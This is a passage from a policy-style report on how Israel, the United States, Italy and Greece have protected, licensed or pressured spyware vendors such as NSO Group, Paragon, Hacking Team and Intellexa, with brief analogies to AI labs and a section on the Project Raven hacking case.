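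A ministry spokesperson told the Guardian that the ministry "rejects the claim" that it acted to harm or obstruct the American case. This statement does not deny the seizure. Officials may sincerely have thought they were only protecting secrets, but WhatsApp would have had the same trouble getting the files whatever their motive.

### Two courts with opposite demands

The seizure left NSO with conflicting legal duties. If it gave WhatsApp the files, it would violate an Israeli court order, and if it withheld them, it could lose the lawsuit in California. An AI lab could have the same problem if its government wanted research kept secret and someone sued the lab abroad.

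American judges do not have to give way to foreign secrecy rules. Hamilton used a test from an earlier case, *Richmark*, to weigh how important and specific the requested information was against the restrictions on releasing it. According to a February 2024 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NSO had sought to be excused from discovery because of both American and Israeli restrictions. Hamilton refused to excuse NSO entirely but accepted that it might not have to produce everything. In November 2023, she also rejected the argument that the case should be dismissed because a court elsewhere would be more suitable (Law360, 2023).

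Hamilton's February order required NSO to disclose fully how the spyware worked, including how it extracted data. NSO had offered information only on how Pegasus got onto a phone. Hamilton did not make the company reveal its client list or how its servers were set up. Five months later, WhatsApp's lawyers said they had still not received any documents about the spyware.

NSO argued that the February order had not technically granted WhatsApp's request for the code. The code it eventually produced came from only one server, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could view it. NSO said WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers or ask the Israeli government, which had seized NSO's files, for an export licence to use the code in the United States.

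This arrangement helped NSO because, as Uren points out, the company could say that it was simply obeying Israeli law. NSO told the reporters that "as a law-abiding company" it could not comment. It also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. In Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says secrecy is the main thing NSO and similar companies sell. NSO would probably have resisted giving up its customer list even if Israel had not objected.

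It is unclear how much NSO welcomed the seizure. The officials met with NSO a day after WhatsApp's request, which suggests that the company may have alerted them. Scott Horton, who teaches at Columbia Law School, says the seizure makes sense only if NSO is "an integral part of the Israeli defense establishment". This seems too strong, since a government might also seize a contractor's files because it does not trust the contractor to protect them.

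Hamilton did not accept the Israeli restrictions as an excuse for NSO's conduct. In December 2024 she found that NSO had repeatedly disobeyed her discovery orders, and called the Israelis-only arrangement "simply impracticable" for a Californian lawsuit. WhatsApp asked her to end the case in its favour as a penalty. She chose a milder sanction, treating it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers. NSO maintained that its program chose servers just as the ordinary WhatsApp app does, but because the code was kept secret, there was no evidence to support this possible defence.

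### From $167 million to $4 million

In her December ruling, Hamilton found NSO liable on all three remaining claims. NSO argued that its customers operated Pegasus, but she pointed out that the federal law also covers people who conspire with a hacker. NSO's other main defence was that Pegasus took information from the phones, not from WhatsApp's servers. Hamilton considered it enough that Pegasus had obtained details of the phones through those servers. After WhatsApp fixed the original breach, NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection, which she took as proof of intent.

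A jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025, but Hamilton reduced this to $4 million that October, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users* reports that she thought NSO's behaviour did not meet the "particularly egregious" standard needed to justify the jury's figure. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit Against Spyware* (2025).

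The October ruling also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. The ban could hurt the company far more than the damages. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes NSO's warning to the judge that it could "force NSO out of business". NSO had reason to exaggerate, but WhatsApp was clearly a valuable route into phones. In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during NSO's appeal.

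The appeal covers liability, damages and the injunction (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026)). It was still under way in August 2026, when NSO argued that if the court reversed any other part of the judgment, it should also cancel an award of legal fees to WhatsApp (MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026)).

By then Meta had accused NSO of ignoring the ban. On 8 June 2026 Meta said it was asking Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. According to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), Meta had disrupted new attempts, which it tied to NSO, to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. Meta also accused NSO of testing its products on WhatsApp accounts and groups (The Jerusalem Post's *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*).

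Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt for allegedly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who said he had found 23 new accounts with technical and behavioural signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them because it feared that spyware makers would learn to avoid detection. Hamilton said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding those details and had not provided the clear and convincing evidence she needed.

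Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said requiring such disclosures would give the spyware industry "complete impunity". Her concern is reasonable, but so is a judge's reluctance to punish a company using evidence the company cannot properly test. Hamilton had also penalised NSO in 2024 for withholding its code. Her decision means WhatsApp did not prove its case, but it does not show that NSO obeyed the injunction.

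### Delay or prevention?

The main effect of Israel's protection of NSO was to delay WhatsApp's case. The ruling on liability came more than five years after WhatsApp sued, but the seizure explains only part of that time. The immunity appeals took at least two years, and disputes over discovery took up most of 2023 and 2024. WhatsApp could win without the full code because NSO did not dispute the basics of how its program worked. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that WhatsApp also questioned NSO witnesses before trial, and that some testified in California.

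Apple sued NSO separately in 2021 and asked to drop the case in September 2024. *Apple Files to Drop Lawsuit against NSO Following Revelations by Forbidden Stories* (Abreu, 2024) describes Apple's filing. Apple said the reports of Israeli interference made it concerned about whether it could get the documents it needed, though it took no position on whether the reports were true. It also said that disclosing its own files could harm its work against spyware, and that NSO had weakened while other spyware makers had emerged. Israel's intervention may therefore have helped end Apple's lawsuit, but it was not the only reason.

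People whose phones were hacked have had less success than WhatsApp, often for reasons unrelated to the seizure. Hamilton's 2024 ruling lists three lawsuits that other American judges dismissed, including one by journalists in El Salvador, mainly because the people and events involved were foreign. An appeals court has since revived the journalists' case, according to the Knight Institute. The damages NSO owes go to WhatsApp, not to the owners of the 1,400 devices. Hamilton also did not make NSO hand over its client list, so WhatsApp won without NSO having to identify the governments that chose the targets.

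## How the United States gained leverage over NSO and Paragon

WhatsApp needed more than five years to win its case against NSO, but the US Commerce Department acted without going to court. On 3 November 2021 it put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List. Four years later, American investors bought NSO for a small fraction of what it had owed its lenders. Washington had leverage because NSO relied on American equipment and badly wanted American customers, even though no American agency could cancel its Israeli export licences or search its offices.

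### The 2021 blacklisting

A committee chaired by the Commerce Department, with members from Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, made the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) says there was evidence that both firms had supplied spyware to governments that used it against "government officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics, and embassy workers". It also says their tools helped authoritarian governments pursue dissidents abroad. A month later, it emerged that someone had used Pegasus to spy on American diplomats (The Intercept, 2023), which helped explain the mention of embassy workers.

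The grounds for the listing therefore combined human rights with self-protection. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that people apparently close to NSO have called the listing "entirely political" and complained that officials never explained it. The second complaint is wrong because the bureau gave reasons, though its announcement did not include the underlying evidence.

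Suppliers now need a licence to provide NSO with American technology, even when it comes from a third country or changes hands inside Israel. The usual exceptions don't apply, and officials refuse applications by default. But the listing does not stop Americans from investing in NSO or buying its products, or NSO from selling Pegasus to foreign police forces.

### Debts and lost customers

It is hard to measure from outside how much the listing hurt NSO's supplies. Four years later, Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair* still cited easier purchases of American equipment and software as one benefit of getting off the list.

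The damage to NSO's finances is clearer. Lenders had lent it roughly $500 million to buy back shares from Francisco Partners, the private equity firm that used to control it. NSO lost money for years after the listing, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. In March 2023, after a restructuring, the lenders transferred the company to Omri Lavie, one of its founders. Lavie reportedly returned it to a slight profit, so the company could still make money despite the listing. But the 2025 sale erased the debt, which Globes puts at $600 million, and this has presumably made other lenders more wary of spyware firms.

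The effect on sales may have come mostly through Israel. Globes reports that Israel's Defense Ministry limited spyware sales to about 30 democracies at the request of the United States, and that NSO lost business as a result, while Candiru and QuaDream sold assets or closed. If so, Washington influenced who NSO could sell to by pressing the government that licensed its sales. But Globes and Orbach's original report disagree on when the change happened and whether India stayed on the list, so Globes may also be wrong about who asked for the cut. NSO was also facing two American lawsuits and repeated hacking scandals at the time, any of which could have driven customers away.

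NSO's spending on lobbyists suggests how much it thought the listing was harming it. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024, and more than fifteen lobbying, law and PR firms since 2018. Israel could decide which countries received Pegasus, but it had to ask the United States for relief from the listing. Its Defense Ministry said it would press the Biden administration on the matter, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel lobbies hard to get controversial spy firm off US blacklist* (2021). Netanyahu's office later approached Washington directly, without success.

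### Biden's order on federal spyware

In March 2023 President Joe Biden added a second form of pressure by restricting, though not banning outright, federal agencies' use of spyware. *Executive Order 14093* (Federal Register, 2023) bars an agency from using a product operationally if the agency determines, on credible information, that the product poses significant security risks to the US government or significant risks of improper use by foreigners.

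The order lists warning signs for both security risks and improper use. Spyware may be a security risk if a foreign government has used it to break into American government computers, or if its vendor keeps customers' data without permission or is controlled by a government that spies on the United States. Improper use includes intimidating journalists, activists or political opponents, and tracking Americans without proper legal authority. The order covers everything a vendor sells, so one abusive customer can put its whole federal business at risk. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has dealt with the problem, for instance by cancelling the customer's contract, which gives vendors a way to recover.

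A senior official must personally certify that a product passes, and the agency must give the president's national security adviser up to seven days' notice before using it. The official can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Testing and research are exempt. The order does not restrict what state and local police can buy, as Hatami (2025) points out in *Washington’s Pegasus Spyware Problem*.

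Donald Trump's return to office did not end the order. Panagiotopoulos cites reports that the White House does not plan to rescind it. In April 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told members of Congress that it had certified a spyware tool under the order. A senator was still demanding documents under it that July, and there has been no report of its repeal since. It is unclear how much the order restrains agencies, because the agency that wants the spyware also judges the risk.

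### Paragon's American strategy

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli rival of NSO, tried to win American approval while it was still developing its spyware, Graphite. In 2019 it hired WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy co-founded by Antony Blinken, who later became secretary of state. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that WestExec advised Paragon on the American and European markets and on its ethical commitments. Between 2023 and 2025, Paragon spent at least $380,000 on another Washington firm, Holland & Knight.

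Paragon also sought a list of allied countries where the United States would not object to seeing Graphite. *Good News* (Uren, 2025) quotes a 2023 Financial Times report that put the number at 35, mostly in the European Union. One person familiar with Paragon's decisions said the aim was that "the US should see them as the good guys". As an Israeli company, Paragon still needed Israeli licences, but it was planning its sales around what it thought the US government would accept.

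In September 2024 ICE gave Paragon a $2 million contract without competitive bidding, and in October it ordered work to stop. Both dates come from a July 2026 letter by Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (Peters 2026). According to three Democrats in the House of Representatives, the Biden administration wanted to check whether the contract complied with the 2023 executive order (Lee, Brown and Ansari 2025). Late in 2024 AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, bought Paragon. Israeli newspapers reported a price of $500 million, rising to as much as $900 million if the company met growth targets.

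On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp said that about 90 of its users, including journalists, had been targeted with Paragon's Graphite spyware. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, which had embarrassed Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. In February Paragon cut off its Italian government customers, reportedly for breaching a contract term that forbade targeting journalists or civil society.

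Italy and Paragon disagree about what happened. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee found in June that the country's services had used Graphite on migrant-rescue activists, which it considered lawful. It found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered Italy a way to check and had ended the contracts when Italy declined. A week after the committee's report, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, confirmed Graphite infections on the phones of two other journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague. Nobody has publicly established who ordered those attacks.

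ICE reactivated its contract with Paragon in August 2025. By then Paragon had an American owner and had dropped a customer accused of abuse, the kind of remedy agencies are supposed to consider under the 2023 order. But the administration had also changed, and the new one may have cared less about the risks.

ICE (2026) told the House members that it had certified "the specific tool" as posing no significant risk of either kind, and that it needed the technology to pursue fentanyl traffickers who use encrypted messaging. Its letter did not name Paragon or explain how officials had weighed the Italian case. The lawmakers complained that they had received none of the records they needed to check ICE's claim (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response*, 2026). Peters, whose staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025, wanted to know how often ICE had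 used Graphite on Americans.

### Buying NSO

The American defence contractor L3Harris tried to buy NSO's hacking technology in 2022. When the talks became public that June, a White House official said that such a deal would raise serious counterintelligence and security concerns, and L3Harris soon dropped the bid. The New York Times reported in July that the company's representatives had told the Israelis that American intelligence officials quietly supported the purchase. This is plausible, because some American officials had wanted the technology well before others blacklisted NSO. The FBI had obtained Pegasus for testing in 2019 and seriously considered using it.

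According to Calcalist, the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds joined the board of NSO's holding company in 2023, tried to buy NSO that June, and resigned two months later when the attempt failed. In October 2025, a group of investors led by Simonds agreed to buy NSO for tens of millions of dollars, and the founders no longer hold a stake.

On 9 November NSO named David Friedman as its chairman. Friedman had been Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then ambassador to Israel, and he promised to use those ties to rebuild NSO's American business and recruit law enforcement agencies as customers. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the sale would help get NSO off the blacklist. They had reason to try someone better connected, because in May 2025 National Security Council officials had turned down a request from NSO's lobbyists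 for a meeting, saying the company had not been open about why it wanted one.

The new owners still answer to Israel's Defense Ministry. The sale needed DECA's approval, and NSO says it will keep operating from Israel under the ministry's supervision. Israeli export controls apply whoever owns NSO, because Pegasus is exported from Israel. Simonds's group could try to move the engineers and code to the United States, but that would presumably need an Israeli licence too, and NSO would then come under American export controls as well.

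Washington has no matching power over the purchase because, as Hatami notes, the committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies does not review American takeovers of foreign ones. The government can still pressure NSO's American owners, since they and their other businesses are within its reach. The purchase therefore gave the United States more influence over NSO, but Israel kept its veto over sales.

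The purchase also left NSO on the Entity List. Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership, perhaps with a new corporate structure, could make the listing redundant because it covers only foreign companies, but NSO is still an Israeli company. Candiru's $30 million sale to Integrity Partners was reportedly meant to get around the American restrictions, but Candiru was still listed a year later. According to DAWN, a campaign group that opposes NSO's removal, the formal way to get off the list is to apply to the committee with evidence that the company has stopped the conduct that got it listed and taken steps to prevent more.

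NSO is almost certainly still on the list. It was there in March 2026, and a copy of *NSO Group*, a page on the small tracking site SpyLedger, showed the designation as active in July. The Commerce Department changes the list by publishing a rule, and no rule removing NSO had been reported by early December 2026.

### Better behaviour or new loyalties

Uren argues that access to the American market disciplines the industry. An American owner can win federal contracts if its spyware company behaves, and can lose most of its investment if the company acts recklessly and attracts sanctions. On this view, the rise to 31 American investors in 2024 was good news because it gave the government more investors to pressure. Graham and colleagues, who counted them, think the investors' money undermines the American campaign against spyware.

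Paragon, which limited its customers in advance and gave up a European government's business within days of a scandal, is the best evidence for Uren's view. NSO fits it less well. In October 2026 Citizen Lab said with high confidence that someone had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić with Pegasus that year, using an attack that required no click. Đokić is rector of the University of Belgrade and supports Serbia's anti-corruption protests. Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reports that this was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia in 2026. The customer may have signed its contract long before Simonds arrived, and NSO may since have cut it off. But NSO's new owners had promised stronger governance, and Pegasus was found on a government critic's phone months after they took over.

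The other reading is that these companies learned to please Washington, which only sometimes meant behaving better. Paragon's list of 35 countries consisted of places where the United States would not object, but the lack of a US objection does not show that a country's police can be trusted with spyware. NSO's buyers also had a reason to prefer lobbying to reform, because the blacklisting had lowered the company's price and they stood to gain if they could get it lifted. They chose a chairman with access to the president. Hatami argues that American ownership gives NSO political cover and makes it harder to restrict.

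The two readings were hard to tell apart under Biden, because a firm that wanted federal business also had to worry about its spyware being used against journalists and dissidents, but they have been easier to separate since. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware maker, and its other signals about the industry have been mixed. If spyware firms now restrained themselves mainly by choice, their restraint should continue under a government that cares less about it. The Serbian infections are evidence against this, though they involve only one vendor.

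Paragon's relationship with ICE would be a better test than its decision to drop Italy, which lost the company one customer but probably helped it with a more important one. If ICE used Graphite on American journalists, Paragon would have reason to keep quiet to protect the contract, its owner's other federal business and its standing in Washington. The redirected-loyalty reading therefore seems more accurate, at least for a firm whose most valuable customer is also the government it is trying to please.

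## Hacking Team in Italy and Intellexa in Greece

Israel may be an unusual host state, since its Defense Ministry licenses spyware. In Italy and Greece, civilian ministries license it, and EU rules require them to consider the risk that it will be used for repression. If Italy and Greece treated their firms similarly to how Israel treated its own, the Israeli pattern probably stems more from governments' demand for spyware than from anything specific to Israel.

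### Italy's freeze of 2014

Hacking Team was a Milan company with about 40 employees and, by 2013, about 40 government clients. Its product, Remote Control System, stole files and emails from infected computers and phones and recorded conversations. The first customer was a local police branch that dealt with internet crime. *Il caso ‘Hacking Team’* (Pierozzi, 2017) quotes a description of the company as the monopoly supplier to Italian law enforcement.

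In July 2015, a hacker called Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, which show what happened inside the company. Their authenticity is less in doubt than that of the Israeli ministry's leaked files. *Fear This Man* (Kushner, 2016) reports that chief executive David Vincenzetti, when asked about the exposure of his private emails, said anyone who wanted to read them could.

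In March 2014 the British campaign group Privacy International wrote to Italian export officials, asking them to impose a catch-all control on Hacking Team's exports. It cited evidence from Citizen Lab that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's software. The Ministry of Economic Development imposed the control that autumn and later confirmed this to the group, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The order referred to "possible uses concerning internal repression and violations of human rights".

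This was a licensing requirement rather than a ban, but sales had to stop until approvals came. Vincenzetti, who owned roughly a third of the shares, warned a colleague that the company had about €2 million and spent about €500,000 a month, which gave it four months. He also feared that customers would sue for breach of contract.

Hacking Team asked its Italian customers for help. The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Confirm Hacking Team Sells Spyware to Repressive Countries* (2015) reports that the company turned to the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) and the prime minister's office, as well as the regional government in Milan, which had helped fund the company. In emails that Pierozzi quotes, Vincenzetti wrote that the company was applying as much pressure as it could, and that the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the police and a Carabinieri special operations unit were taking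 an interest.

On 11 November he warned Antonello Vitale, a general in the foreign intelligence service, that if the company failed it would be very hard to rebuild a team that could help its customers, "YOU first of all", against Russia and Islamic State. Vitale was already sympathetic. CIO's *Hacking Team CEO insists tools were not compromised* quotes a message from that month in which Vitale said they were all protecting a technological niche "as important to the country as bread".

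The ministry withdrew the order in November, after senior military officials intervened. Accounts differ on how much freedom this gave the company. Pierozzi describes a temporary exemption, but Vincenzetti later told his staff that the company had needed permission for each sale outside Europe from October 2014 until April 2015. New EU-wide controls on intrusion software, which took effect in January 2015, may explain part of the difference.

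### Did the customers weaken the regulator?

Pressure on the ministry probably helped persuade it to drop the order, though the emails do not show whose intervention was decisive. Vincenzetti wrote that he had involved so many people that he no longer knew where the strongest pressure had come from. Pierozzi found that some came from inside the ministry, where a senior official had interceded to help the company get its licences. The ministry also had an innocent reason to drop the order, because the new EU controls would soon make a catch-all unnecessary.

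But the EU controls do not explain why the ministry gave Hacking Team such a broad export licence in spring 2015. Officials had originally proposed to approve exports deal by deal, and talks then moved to a single "global" licence for countries that had joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists 46 countries covered by the final licence, most of them outside the Arrangement, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. Until April 2018, the licence would let the company export to these countries without asking first, though it still had to report where it exported.

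The list also included Ethiopia, so the ministry had pre-approved sales there. Weeks earlier, Citizen Lab had published new evidence that Hacking Team's software was used in an attack on an Ethiopian journalist in exile. Even Hacking Team had doubts about this customer and had temporarily suspended its account, mainly because the customer's clumsiness had exposed the company's technology. It later restored the account, after an executive pointed out that €700,000 was "a relevant sum".

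The police and intelligence services had reason to oppose the 2014 order. It did not stop them using the software in Italy, but foreign sales paid for a tool they relied on at home, and they had no obvious second supplier. After the 2015 leak, the head of the national police told a government hearing that his officers had been forced to stop using the software, which damaged terrorism investigations. Pierozzi blames this dependence partly on a fear that foreign vendors would spy on their customers.

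Some evidence suggests the regulator still had influence. On 24 November 2014, Hacking Team cut off Sudan's intelligence service, which had paid it €960,000 in 2012. That month the company's chief operating officer wrote that Sudan was the most sensitive country in its talks with the ministry. UN investigators were also asking about Sudan by then, and Privacy International credits them with the cancellation.

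### Egypt and the lost licence

The leak exposed Hacking Team's customer list in July 2015, but the ministry did not revoke the company's global licence until 31 March 2016. That was about two months after the body of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student who had been tortured and killed, was found in Egypt, one of the company's customers.

The ministry said only that the political situation had changed in one of seven countries that had received exports in 2015, a list that included Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* adds that the ministry had consulted the foreign, interior and defence ministries. Egypt is the obvious candidate, though the ministry did not name it. If Egypt was the country, a diplomatic crisis led the ministry to revoke the licence when a year of evidence about other victims had not. American anger seems to have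 similarly prompted Israel to cut its export list in 2021.

The revocation was also milder than it sounded, because Hacking Team could still sell within the EU without a licence and apply for individual licences elsewhere, as in late 2014. Its spokesman expected the company to get them. The ministry could still act when a sale became embarrassing, and in 2017 it revoked another surveillance export to Egypt, according to Privacy International's *Italy Cancels Surveillance Export To Egypt*.

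### Predator and the Greek state

Intellexa, a group of companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells phone spyware called Predator. In December 2022 the Greek foreign ministry acknowledged to the New York Times that it had issued Intellexa two export licences in November 2021. The newspaper reported that Greece had approved sales to Madagascar. A European Parliament inquiry also concluded that Greece had facilitated an export of Predator that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes, later abused. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports this finding in its 2024 study *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*.

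Greece granted the two licences about two months after the EU tightened its rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that the new regulation included a catch-all for surveillance products, similar to the measure Italy had tried in 2014. But national officials still decide on licences, so the stronger rules depended on the Greek government's willingness to apply them.

By then someone was using Predator inside Greece. In March 2022 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that his phone had been infected and that the National Intelligence Service (EYP) had separately wiretapped him. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader, learned that he had been a Predator target while a member of the European Parliament. More than 90 people were eventually identified as targets, and senior officials in the prime minister's administration resigned.

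Sources disagree on whether anyone has shown that EYP also ran the spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) says journalists revealed that EYP had targeted people with Predator. MFRR, a European press freedom group, says nobody has established that EYP used or requested it. MFRR's position is safer. In July 2024 Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026).

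On 26 February 2026, after 39 hearings, an Athens court convicted Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa shareholder Felix Bitzios and the businessman Yiannis Lavranos, whose company, Krikel, had allegedly bought Predator. The offences were unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data. The Record reports sentences of more than 126 years, of which Greek law requires the defendants to serve only eight.

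All four stayed free pending an appeal. Dilian told reporters that the verdict was "fundamentally irreconcilable with the evidentiary record" (ICIJ, *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*, 2026).

The judge said the four appeared to have acted with "unknown third parties", who could include Greek and foreign intelligence officers, and let the trial records go to prosecutors, which may lead to a case against officials. So far the criminal case has involved the sellers and an alleged buyer but no one in government, and the charges did not concern the export licences. Unlike in Israel, a court in Greece punished spyware executives, but the two countries look more similar in the state's own part in the affair.

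### Moving to another jurisdiction

A spyware firm can benefit from moving between jurisdictions because the government that licenses its exports often depends on where it is registered. Within the EU, an exporter applies to the member state where it is established, and sales between member states generally need no licence. A group with several subsidiaries can therefore sign a contract through the subsidiary whose government is most likely to approve the export.

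Dilian ran his business from Cyprus until 2019, when he showed a Forbes reporter a van full of surveillance equipment and the Cypriot police opened an investigation. He then moved operations to Greece. In July 2023, the United States put four Intellexa companies on the Entity List, spread across Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. The Record describes Hamou as a specialist in moving companies offshore.

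QuaDream kept its developers in Israel. Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that QuaDream sold its spyware abroad through InReach, a company registered in Cyprus, and that a legal dispute between the two companies had exposed the arrangement. This structure makes it harder for Israeli officials to see who is buying, but it does not necessarily take the product outside Israeli law, because the code still has to leave Israel. Similarly, an AI lab that moved its headquarters abroad but left its researchers behind would not necessarily escape its original country's law.

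Hacking Team considered a more complete move. In late 2013, before the new controls applied, Vincenzetti was negotiating to sell a majority stake to Saudi Arabia. He wrote that the new company should be "in a country which will not impair the export of our technology". The talks failed, and Vincenzetti later said he did not recall the correspondence. Moving would have meant leaving the Italian agencies whose support saved the company a year later.

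Sanctions on individuals are harder to escape this way. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Dilian and Hamou personally, along with several Intellexa companies, over spyware used against Americans. Sanctions on a person freeze that person's US assets and bar Americans from doing business with them, wherever their companies are registered. But the US government can lift them. In December 2025 the Trump administration removed three people from the sanctions list, including Hamou, and a US official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. The Athens court convicted Hamou less than two months later. Dilian remained under sanctions.

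### What the market data covers

The Atlantic Council's 2024 dataset is the main attempt to measure how common such arrangements are. It covers 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023, but only 49 are spyware vendors. The rest are 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. Graham and colleagues' 2025 edition raised the number of entities to 561.

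The increase does not mean the market grew by 29 percent in a year, because researchers may have found companies and investors that already existed. The Atlantic Council calls its first dataset an incomplete sample. Its sources are also more likely to cover firms that appear in company registries or have attracted journalists, so vendors that hide their ownership well may be missing.

The data is most useful for tracing connections, such as a founder who reappears at a new vendor or a subsidiary in a country with weaker controls. It identifies jurisdiction hopping as one of six trends in the market. But a registration in Cyprus does not show why the owners chose it, since they may have wanted lower taxes or easier access to European customers. To test whether export controls drive firms abroad, researchers would need to compare the dates of new subsidiaries with those of licence refusals,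 which governments rarely publish.

The dataset is also a poor guide to the size of the trade, because it maps sellers and their backers rather than sales. The Atlantic Council traced a popular estimate of $12 billion a year to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

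## Intelligence veterans at spyware firms and AI labs

Many engineers at spyware firms learned to break into phones in a government's intelligence service, and AI labs now recruit former security officials too. A government may be able to influence a firm through such people without issuing any order. Company registries can show who owns a spyware firm, but not where its engineers trained.

An intelligence veteran who has spent years hacking phones for a state knows what states want to buy and which officials to call. Some veterans also still have legal duties to the state. Secrecy agreements bind former American intelligence staff for life, and an army can call up its reservists. Veterans may also find it hard to refuse requests from old colleagues, out of loyalty or in the hope of a future contract.

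Board members without a security clearance cannot check advice that rests on classified information. If a director with a clearance tells them that a model is too dangerous to release but that the reasons are secret, they can only take the advice or ignore it. The proposed clearances for cryptography researchers at AI labs could cause the same problem within a research team.

### Project Raven

Project Raven, a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates, began as licensed American work. From about 2009, an American contractor that Reuters later identified as CyberPoint trained and supported an Emirati government agency. Many of its staff on Raven had worked in US intelligence. The work counted as a defence service, so CyberPoint needed the State Department's approval. The last agreement, signed in 2014, barred everyone involved from targeting Americans and from passing services or data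 to third parties without the department's consent.

These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, its 2021 settlement with three members of the team, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. At the end of 2015 the UAE began moving its contracts from CyberPoint to a local competitor, DarkMatter. DarkMatter lacked the hacking expertise, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay, and they kept working in the same building at the same terminals.

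CyberPoint warned the managers, in writing and in person, that its licence would not cover them at DarkMatter and that they would need their own. None applied for one. For about two months, staff from the two companies worked side by side, and DarkMatter's new managers got CyberPoint employees to reveal controlled information, although some of the employees protested.

In May 2016 Baier bought a zero-click exploit from an American company for about $750,000. As sold, it alerted the phone's owner, collected no data and could have led investigators back to the sender. The team added a control panel for operators, a chain of servers that hid where the attack came from, and malware that copied the phone's contents, and called the result Karma. Later that year Baier paid another American company more than $1.3 million for a package that became Karma 2. It succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts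 until a software update in August 2017 made it much less effective. The three men admitted that they managed or supported staff who carried out thousands of operations with the two systems.

Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* reports that the team used Karma on the iPhones of activists who had criticised the UAE's human rights record. Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who worked on Raven and then exposed it to Reuters, alleged that the victims also included American citizens. The men admitted in the settlement that the operation had broken into computers in the United States, but this does not confirm that any of the victims were American citizens.

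Former operatives told Reuters they had thought the work was legal because their superiors assured them the US government had approved it. The project did have American approval at CyberPoint, so a junior analyst who followed the managers to DarkMatter might well have believed them. The analyst would also have had trouble checking, since few people were allowed to know about the project. The three managers had much less excuse after CyberPoint's warnings.

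Prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to break export and hacking laws, but agreed to drop the case if they kept to the settlement for three years. Baier had to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. Each sum equals the minimum that each man gained from DarkMatter after federal income tax, so the penalties may have done little more than take back their pay. The three also agreed never to hold an American security clearance again, and never to work for the UAE's security agencies or the companies that hack for them.

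Raven gives little support to the worry that intelligence veterans stay loyal to their old service. Baier and Adams had both worked in US intelligence, and they later ran operations for another state that accessed American computers. The licence gave the US government some say over the project while CyberPoint ran it, but the government lost that say when the managers changed employers. Stroud, who also came from US intelligence, exposed the project, and some of the CyberPoint staff had objected earlier. An outsider could not have predicted from their shared background which of them would cooperate.

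### Limits on working for foreign governments

When the Raven managers moved to DarkMatter, American law required little of former intelligence staff who took jobs with foreign governments. A 2014 law only made them report such jobs for up to two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*.

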